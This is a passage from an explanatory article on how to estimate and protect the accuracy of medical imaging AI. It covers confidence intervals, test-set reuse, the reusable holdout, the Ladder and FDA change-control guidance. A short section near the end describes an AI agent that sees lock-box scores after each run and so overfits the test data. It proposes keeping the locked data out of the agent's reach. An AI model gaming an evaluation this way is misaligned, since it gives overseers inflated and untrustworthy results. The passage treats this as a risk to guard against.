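How many patients to lock away therefore depends on what the score is for. A hospital that wants to know one network's accuracy to within five points needs about 200 locked patients, and more if it relies on the AUROC and the disease is rare. A study with 1,000 patients can set aside that many. In a study with 300, doing so would leave only 100 for development, so it is better to judge the method by cross-validation and test the particular network on new patients later. A lock box of 50 is still useful as a check for serious leaks,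 but its score is too imprecise for most other purposes.

### Which interval to calculate

The simple formula for accuracy, known as the Wald interval, breaks down in very small samples. If a network classifies 20 of 20 patients correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval corrects this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result. Its limits are

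The 95% Wilson interval for a proportion p measured on n patients is [ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 85 out of 100, it runs from 77% to 91%, almost the same as the simple formula's 78% to 92%.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared such methods using the results of real models on 24 tasks. Twelve tasks involved classifying images, and the other 12 involved segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour. There were 19 models for each group of tasks. For each model and task, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth, so they knew the true score. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, usually from 10 to 250 cases, and calculated a confidence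 interval for each. A reliable method produces 95% intervals that contain the true score about 95% of the time.

Several of the methods recalculate the score on thousands of bootstrap samples of the test patients, without retraining the network. The percentile bootstrap uses the middle 95% of these scores as its interval. The BCa bootstrap adjusts that interval for bias and skewness. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true score with ten test cases. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

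| Method | Accuracy | Mean Dice score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson | about 95% | does not apply |
| Student's t | not tested | 92.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 91% | 88–89% |
| BCa bootstrap | 88% | 88–89% |

These results favour the Wilson interval for accuracy with up to about 25 cases, and the t interval for the mean of a score such as Dice with about ten. With more cases, the differences between methods are small. André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most dependable method across all settings. BCa was often slightly better for means and for the AUROC in small samples, but it failed badly for medians, where its intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. BCa is the default bootstrap method in the Python library SciPy, so researchers may use it without choosing it.

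A reliable interval can still be too wide to be useful. With ten cases, a typical interval for a classification score was about 0.5 wide. Narrowing it to 0.1, or five points each way, took about 250 cases, which is close to the 196 that the simple formula gives at 85% accuracy. Segmentation needed only about 50 cases for the same width, probably because every pixel of an outline carries information, while a diagnosis is only right or wrong. A width of 0.05 took about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy and more for the AUROC.

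The number of cases needed for a reliable and reasonably narrow interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. Balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases as plain accuracy for similarly reliable intervals. Most failures in classification occurred when one class was rare, and no method could fix that. André and colleagues also assumed that all cases were independent. If a test set contains several images per patient, the bootstrap should draw whole patients, or the interval will usually be too narrow.

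### How often papers report intervals

Calculating a bootstrap interval takes seconds, but researchers rarely do it. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing. Only one gave a confidence interval. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability, although 83.3% claimed to outperform earlier methods.

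The reviewers then reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 papers. They estimated the standard deviation of the Dice scores from the mean, using a curve they had fitted to the results of an earlier competition. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best method was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's score fell within the best method's interval.

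That overlap alone doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance. Both methods are usually tested on the same images, so only a paired comparison is fair, as in the stroke study. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, which examined 347 papers from the same conference, including 126 on classification. They estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was not truly better than the runner-up.

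| | Classification | Segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that tested for statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with more than a 5% probability of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% probability of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

These figures are the shares of papers whose published results leave at least a one-in-twenty chance that their claim is false. They don't mean that 86% of the claims in classification papers are false. The papers didn't report how often the competing methods agreed, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other data sets. Their conclusions stayed the same when they assumed more or less agreement.

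A one-point gain in accuracy is hard to establish. Suppose that one method is right and the other wrong on 15% of the images. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.15/n), or 1.7 points with 500 images. A measured gain of one point is only 0.58 standard errors, and without other information the probability that the new method is no better is about 28%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 4,100 images. This is consistent with the simulations of Christodoulou and colleagues, in which a one-point gain required a test set at least eight times the median of 500.

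## How much harm reusing the test set does, and whether it can be controlled

The margin of error around a lock-box score assumes that the researcher scores one model and stops, but many researchers want to score more. White and colleagues scored ten models on one lock box of 152 stroke patients. A researcher who gets a weak result and can't recruit new patients will be tempted to improve the network and test it on the same people again. The harm depends mostly on whether the researcher chose all the models before seeing any scores or let each score influence the next model.

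### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher has k finished models, and the locked patients had no influence on any of them. For one model tested on n patients, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured accuracy is more than t away from the true one. That probability is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). For k models, the probability that at least one of them is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this limit to 5% and solving for t gives

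t = √( ln(40k) / (2n) ).

When one model is tested on 150 patients, its measured accuracy has a 95% probability of being within 11 percentage points of its true accuracy. For all the measured accuracies to be that reliable together, the margin must widen to 14 points for ten models, 17 for a hundred and 19 for a thousand. The number of models has little effect because the margin depends on its logarithm.

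The bound holds for any true accuracy, so it is wider than it usually needs to be. At an accuracy of 85%, the normal approximation gives an interval of 5.7 points either way for one model and 8.2 points for each of ten. Since the wider intervals cover all ten models at once, they also cover whichever one scores best. Scoring ten fixed models on one lock box therefore widens the interval by about 2.5 points each way, which is tolerable for a fair comparison.

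### When each score shapes the next model

The bound fails when the researcher uses earlier scores to build later models. Suppose, as an extreme example, that she has no useful model and guesses by coin toss whether each of the 150 patients in the locked test set is ill or healthy. She submits 101 such lists of guesses and learns the accuracy of each. By chance, a typical list scores about three percentage points above or below 50%. She keeps the lists that scored above 50% and reverses every answer in the others, so that each list is right about 53.3% of the time on average. Then she takes a majority vote of all 101 lists for each patient.

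For any one patient, the votes are like 101 tosses of a coin that lands on the correct diagnosis 53.3% of the time. The majority is correct with a probability of about 74%. More generally, the vote of k lists has an expected accuracy of about

Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) )

on the locked patients, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The table compares this with simply reporting the best list.

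| Lists scored on 150 patients | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 56% | 59% | 50% |
| 101 | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 63% | 98% | 50% |

Each score reveals a little about the diagnoses in the lock box. Picking the best-scoring list uses very little of that information, while the vote combines it all.

An honest researcher can do something similar unintentionally if she tries a hundred small changes to a network, keeps those that raise the lock-box score and combines them in the final version. Some of the changes may be real improvements, but she can no longer use the lock-box score to tell which.

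Reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy even when the set is large. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 test records and 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the outcome. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was about 63% accurate on the test records, although its true accuracy was 50%.

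### Counting the models that might have been

A guarantee for adaptive reuse has to cover every model the researcher might have built, not only the ones she built. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes these possibilities as a branching tree. Suppose each test tells her only whether the model passed. She starts with one model, and her second depends on whether the first passed, so there are two candidates for the second, four for the third, and so on. Over k tests, that makes 2^k − 1 possible models.

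She builds only k of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the bound must cover all 2^k − 1 possible models instead of k. For ten tests on 150 patients, that is 1,023 models, and the bound grows from 14 points to 19. If she learns the exact score each time, each score has 151 possible values, from 0 to 150 correct, and the bound reaches about 40 points.

These figures are upper bounds on the damage, not forecasts. They show that the damage depends on how much information the researcher reveals about patients in the locked test set, so revealing less limits it.

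### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program that stands between the researcher and the test data. The researcher submits as many models as she likes, but the program often gives an answer that she already knew. Adapted to a lock box of 150 patients and a development set of 600, it works like this:

1. The researcher submits a network together with its development score, for example a cross-validated accuracy of 84%.
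2. The program scores the network on the locked patients and compares the two scores. It adds random noise to its threshold for the comparison, so that she can't work out exactly where the threshold lies.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the development score, 84%. She learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the program returns the lock-box score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
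5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and she needs new patients.

The noise hides the contribution of any single patient, an idea from differential privacy, a mathematical way to publish statistics without revealing data about individuals. Only disagreements between development and test scores use up the budget, so a researcher whose development scores are accurate can query the test set many times. In the simulation with random attributes, the method kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

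The original version compares the test score with the training score. This comparison would be useless for a neural network that has memorised its training patients, because a training score of 100% would nearly always differ from the test score and soon use up the budget. A cross-validated score is the natural replacement for the training score.

Varoquaux calls the reusable holdout "a beautiful improvement" to cross-validation but argues that it can't make a small sample reliable. The method doesn't remove the uncertainty in a score. It builds that uncertainty into the threshold and refuses to draw finer distinctions. (His summary has the noise added when the two scores are close, whereas the published method adds it to the score when they are far apart, but his argument doesn't depend on this.)

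The numbers support him. At an accuracy of 80%, the difference between a score on 600 patients and one on 150 has a standard error of at least 3.7 points. A threshold much lower than two standard errors, or 7.3 points, would use up the budget on chance differences. But if tuning has inflated the development score to 84% and the network gets 78% on the locked patients, the six-point difference is below that threshold. The program will probably return 84%, and the researcher will take it as confirmation. Tuning typically inflates scores by less than the threshold, so the program would usually miss the inflation. With 40,000 development records and 10,000 locked ones, the threshold could be 0.9 points, and the program would easily detect the same six-point difference.

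The noise also makes scores from a small lock box less precise. With 150 patients, noise with a standard deviation of three points raises the standard error of the returned score from 3.3 to 4.4 points. A lock box of 81 patients would give the same precision without the noise, so this protection is equivalent to losing nearly half the patients.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine-learning contests, where contestants submit many models and watch a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new best score only if a model beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step.

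Suppose the best score on a lock box of 150 patients is 80% and the step is four points. A researcher submits a network that gets 82%, and the board still shows 80%. Her next network gets 84.7%, so the board rises to 84%. The one after that gets 87.3%, which is less than four points above 84%, so the board doesn't move. She never learns whether a small change raised or lowered her score, so she can't collect a hundred lucky small changes as in the example of the random guesses.

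The board in this example can rise at most five times before it reaches 100%. After 100 submissions, the tree contains about 1.6 billion possible models, compared with about 10³⁰ if the researcher learned whether each submission passed. The table shows the error bounds calculated from these numbers. With 95% confidence, all 100 measured accuracies are within the listed distance of their true values.

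| What the researcher learns about 100 models | 150 patients | 10,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing until all the models are fixed | 17 points | 2.0 points |
| The best score so far, in steps of four points | 29 points | 3.5 points |
| Whether each model passed | 49 points | 6.0 points |
| The exact score of each model | no useful limit | 21 points |

The Ladder greatly reduces the harm from adaptive reuse at either size. With 10,000 patients, the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the score to be useful. With 150, the score would be guaranteed only to within 29 points, so a model with a measured accuracy of 80% could have a true accuracy of 51%.

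Varoquaux's objection also applies to the Ladder, which he doesn't discuss. The Ladder's step has to be at least about as large as the difference that chance alone produces between two models. If two networks disagree on 15% of 150 patients, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is 3.2 points. With a step of one point, the Ladder would often report chance differences as improvements, while a step of six points would hide nearly every improvement a researcher is likely to make.

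### Versions for medical tests

Makers of medical software have a practical reason to reuse test data. They may retrain a network every few months as new scans arrive, and each version needs testing, but collecting data from several hundred new patients with reliable diagnoses can take years.

Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, simulated a developer who updated a classifier as new training data arrived and kept whichever changes improved its score on one fixed test set. The classifier overfitted the test set even though the developer saw only an overall score, not results for individual cases. The reusable holdout reduced this overfitting substantially but made the reported scores somewhat less certain. Gossmann and colleagues also extended part of the mathematical guarantee to the AUROC, and developed this further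 in *Test data reuse for the evaluation of continuously evolving classification algorithms* (2021).

The AUROC is harder to protect than accuracy because one patient can have more influence on it. Changing the result for one of 150 patients changes the accuracy by at most 0.007. The AUROC compares every ill patient with every healthy one, so changing the output for one of n₁ ill patients can shift it by up to 1/n₁. With 45 ill patients, that is 0.022, and with 15 it is 0.067. The program needs more noise to hide a larger contribution, so a rare disease makes the method even less practical. Feng and colleagues, including Gossmann, write that guarantees of this kind require either test sets too large for many applications or very large amounts of noise.

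Feng and colleagues therefore tell the developer only whether a modification has been approved. They want to keep the probability of approving even one unacceptable modification below a fixed level, such as 10%. The simplest way is a Bonferroni correction, which divides that 10% equally among all the models in the tree. With 15 tests there are 32,767 possible models, so a modification would need a p-value below about 0.000003 for approval.

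That standard is far too strict if most modifications are good, and Feng and colleagues relax it in several ways. When the procedure approves a modification, it passes that modification's share of the 10% on to later tests. One version also takes into account that successive models make similar errors, so testing the next one adds less risk than testing an unrelated model would. In another version, the developer writes down an exact plan for future updates before testing starts. The procedure scores these planned models in secret, and the more closely the actual models resemble them, the smaller the correction.

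To check the protection, they simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The data had 100 variables, six of which affected the outcome, and the initial model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes in sequence and tested each on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change to one of the useless variables passed the test, the developer pushed further in that direction. Without correction, at least one inferior model passed the test in 75% of the simulations. The test indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of such errors at the intended 10%.

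Much of that 75% may not be due to adaptation. Fifty independent tests of changes that make no difference, each with a 10% chance of a false approval, would produce at least one false approval more than 99% of the time. The simulation shows that a developer needs a correction, but it doesn't measure how much worse adaptive reuse is than testing a fixed list of 50 models.

In a second simulation, a well-meaning developer kept refitting the model as data arrived and could test it 15 times on 800 cases. Each approval raised the required improvement by 0.01, so the approvals together also gave a lower limit on the total gain. The developer won approval for an average of two modifications under the plain Bonferroni correction and 5.5 under the version with a written plan. The final approved models had an average AUROC of 0.75 with the plain correction and 0.80 with the written plan.

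Feng and colleagues also used real intensive care records. Their model predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead from vital signs and a few facts about the patient. They trained the initial model on 40 admissions and tested 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. The version with a written plan again did best, though by a smaller margin, because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

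Five hundred admissions is a realistic size for an imaging study, and the procedure works for any kind of model, including neural networks. But it may rarely approve a new model in a much smaller study. Suppose a lock box holds 45 ill and 105 healthy patients, and two networks have AUROCs of about 0.85 and scores that correlate at 0.9. In a single test at the 5% level, the new network must lead by about 0.03. If the researcher allows for ten adaptive tests with a plain Bonferroni correction, it must lead by about 0.07. Feng and colleagues' refinements would reduce the required lead, but most updates improve a network by much less. The procedure also can't provide an accuracy with a confidence interval, which most papers need.

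### Large contests showed little damage

In 2019, two studies suggested that researchers had worried too much about reusing test sets. One, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Contestants may submit many times and see their scores on a public part of the test data. The organisers use a private part only for the final ranking, so comparing scores on the two parts shows how much contestants have overfitted the public one. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

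In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that researchers had used to compare models for years. They followed the original collection methods as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and each point of improvement on the old set came with more than a point of improvement on the new one. If severe overfitting to the old test images had caused the drop, the newest models, which had benefited most from years of published scores, should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, much as a network can lose accuracy when another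 hospital's patients are harder to diagnose.

This is good evidence that ordinary researchers don't behave like the one who collects random guesses. They change a model because they have reason to expect an improvement, and their successive models resemble one another. Feng and colleagues cite two other groups who justify weaker corrections on these grounds.

The result only partly applies to small medical test sets. ImageNet researchers usually report accuracy on 50,000 images. If 1,000 models with a true accuracy of 75% are tested on that many images, the best-of-many formula predicts that the highest score will exceed the true accuracy by 0.6 percentage points if the scores are independent and by 0.2 if they correlate at 0.9. With 150 patients, the scores are 18 times noisier, and the excess rises to 11.5 and 3.6 points.

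Such overfitting would also be hard to detect in a small contest. The schizophrenia contest had test sets of 30 and 28 people, so at an accuracy of 80%, the difference between a model's two scores would have a standard error of about 10 points. An inflation of five points in any single entry would be hard to distinguish from chance. Both 2019 studies also depended on test data that nobody had tuned on. They support reusing a large test set as long as an untouched one is available to check the results, which is a good argument for keeping a lock box.

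In a study with a few hundred scans, testing a few more times on a lock box that has already been opened probably does less harm than the theoretical worst case. A researcher who has to do this should report every score in order, describe what she changed after each one, and treat the lock box as part of the development set from then on.

### When a program runs the experiments

An AI agent can write the training code, start a run, check the score and choose the next change hundreds of times, far more than a person would. But the inflation from choosing the best score grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. With 400 development patients and a true accuracy of 80%, choosing the best of 40 equally good candidates inflates the score by 1.4 points if the candidates' scores correlate at 0.9, and choosing the best of 500 inflates it by 1.9. If the scores are independent, the figures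 are 4.3 and 6.1 points.

Adaptive search can do more harm than this, because each run builds on what scored well in earlier runs. The genetic algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues searched this way, and its gains on the tuning data did not carry over to the lock boxes. An agent that can see the lock-box score after every run would overfit the lock box in the same way. The locked scans and diagnoses should therefore be kept on a system that the agent can't reach, and a person should submit the final network for scoring.

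Unlike a person, an agent can start each outer fold of a nested cross-validation with no memory of the other folds, so the cross-validation can include the entire search. With five outer folds, the search has to be run five times. This works less well on public collections such as ADNI, because the language model behind the agent may have learned from published papers which settings work well for those patients.

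### What the FDA expects

American regulators address both access to test data and its reuse. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) concerns devices that change after they reach the market. A manufacturer can describe planned changes and the method for testing them in advance, then make those changes without a new application each time.

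In its guidance, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will separate the data into training, tuning and test sets, and how it will prevent access to the test data during development. The FDA calls this "sequestration", defined as developers having no access to the test set for the purpose of developing the device. That is close to a lock box, but the FDA doesn't insist on a single use. A manufacturer that plans to test on the same data several times should explain what will stop its developers from learning "substantial information about the test data set and results". The FDA leaves the choice of safeguard to the manufacturer, so the methods of Dwork, Gossmann and Feng are all options.

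The guidance also recommends that a manufacturer record any failed test and not release the modification. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the change plan. This exception is reasonable, for example after a file error, but a manufacturer that used it freely would give itself extra chances at a lucky score. The FDA issued a newer final version in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

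The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, which covers applications more generally, is stricter about where test patients come from. The FDA wants manufacturers to describe the controls that keep test data away from development, and says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. It suggests at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. A lock box drawn at random from the development hospital's patients would meet the request for separation but not the request for different sites.

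The draft is not yet final, but the FDA's agenda for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 1 October 2026, lists the final version among its top priorities (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance is a recommendation, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.
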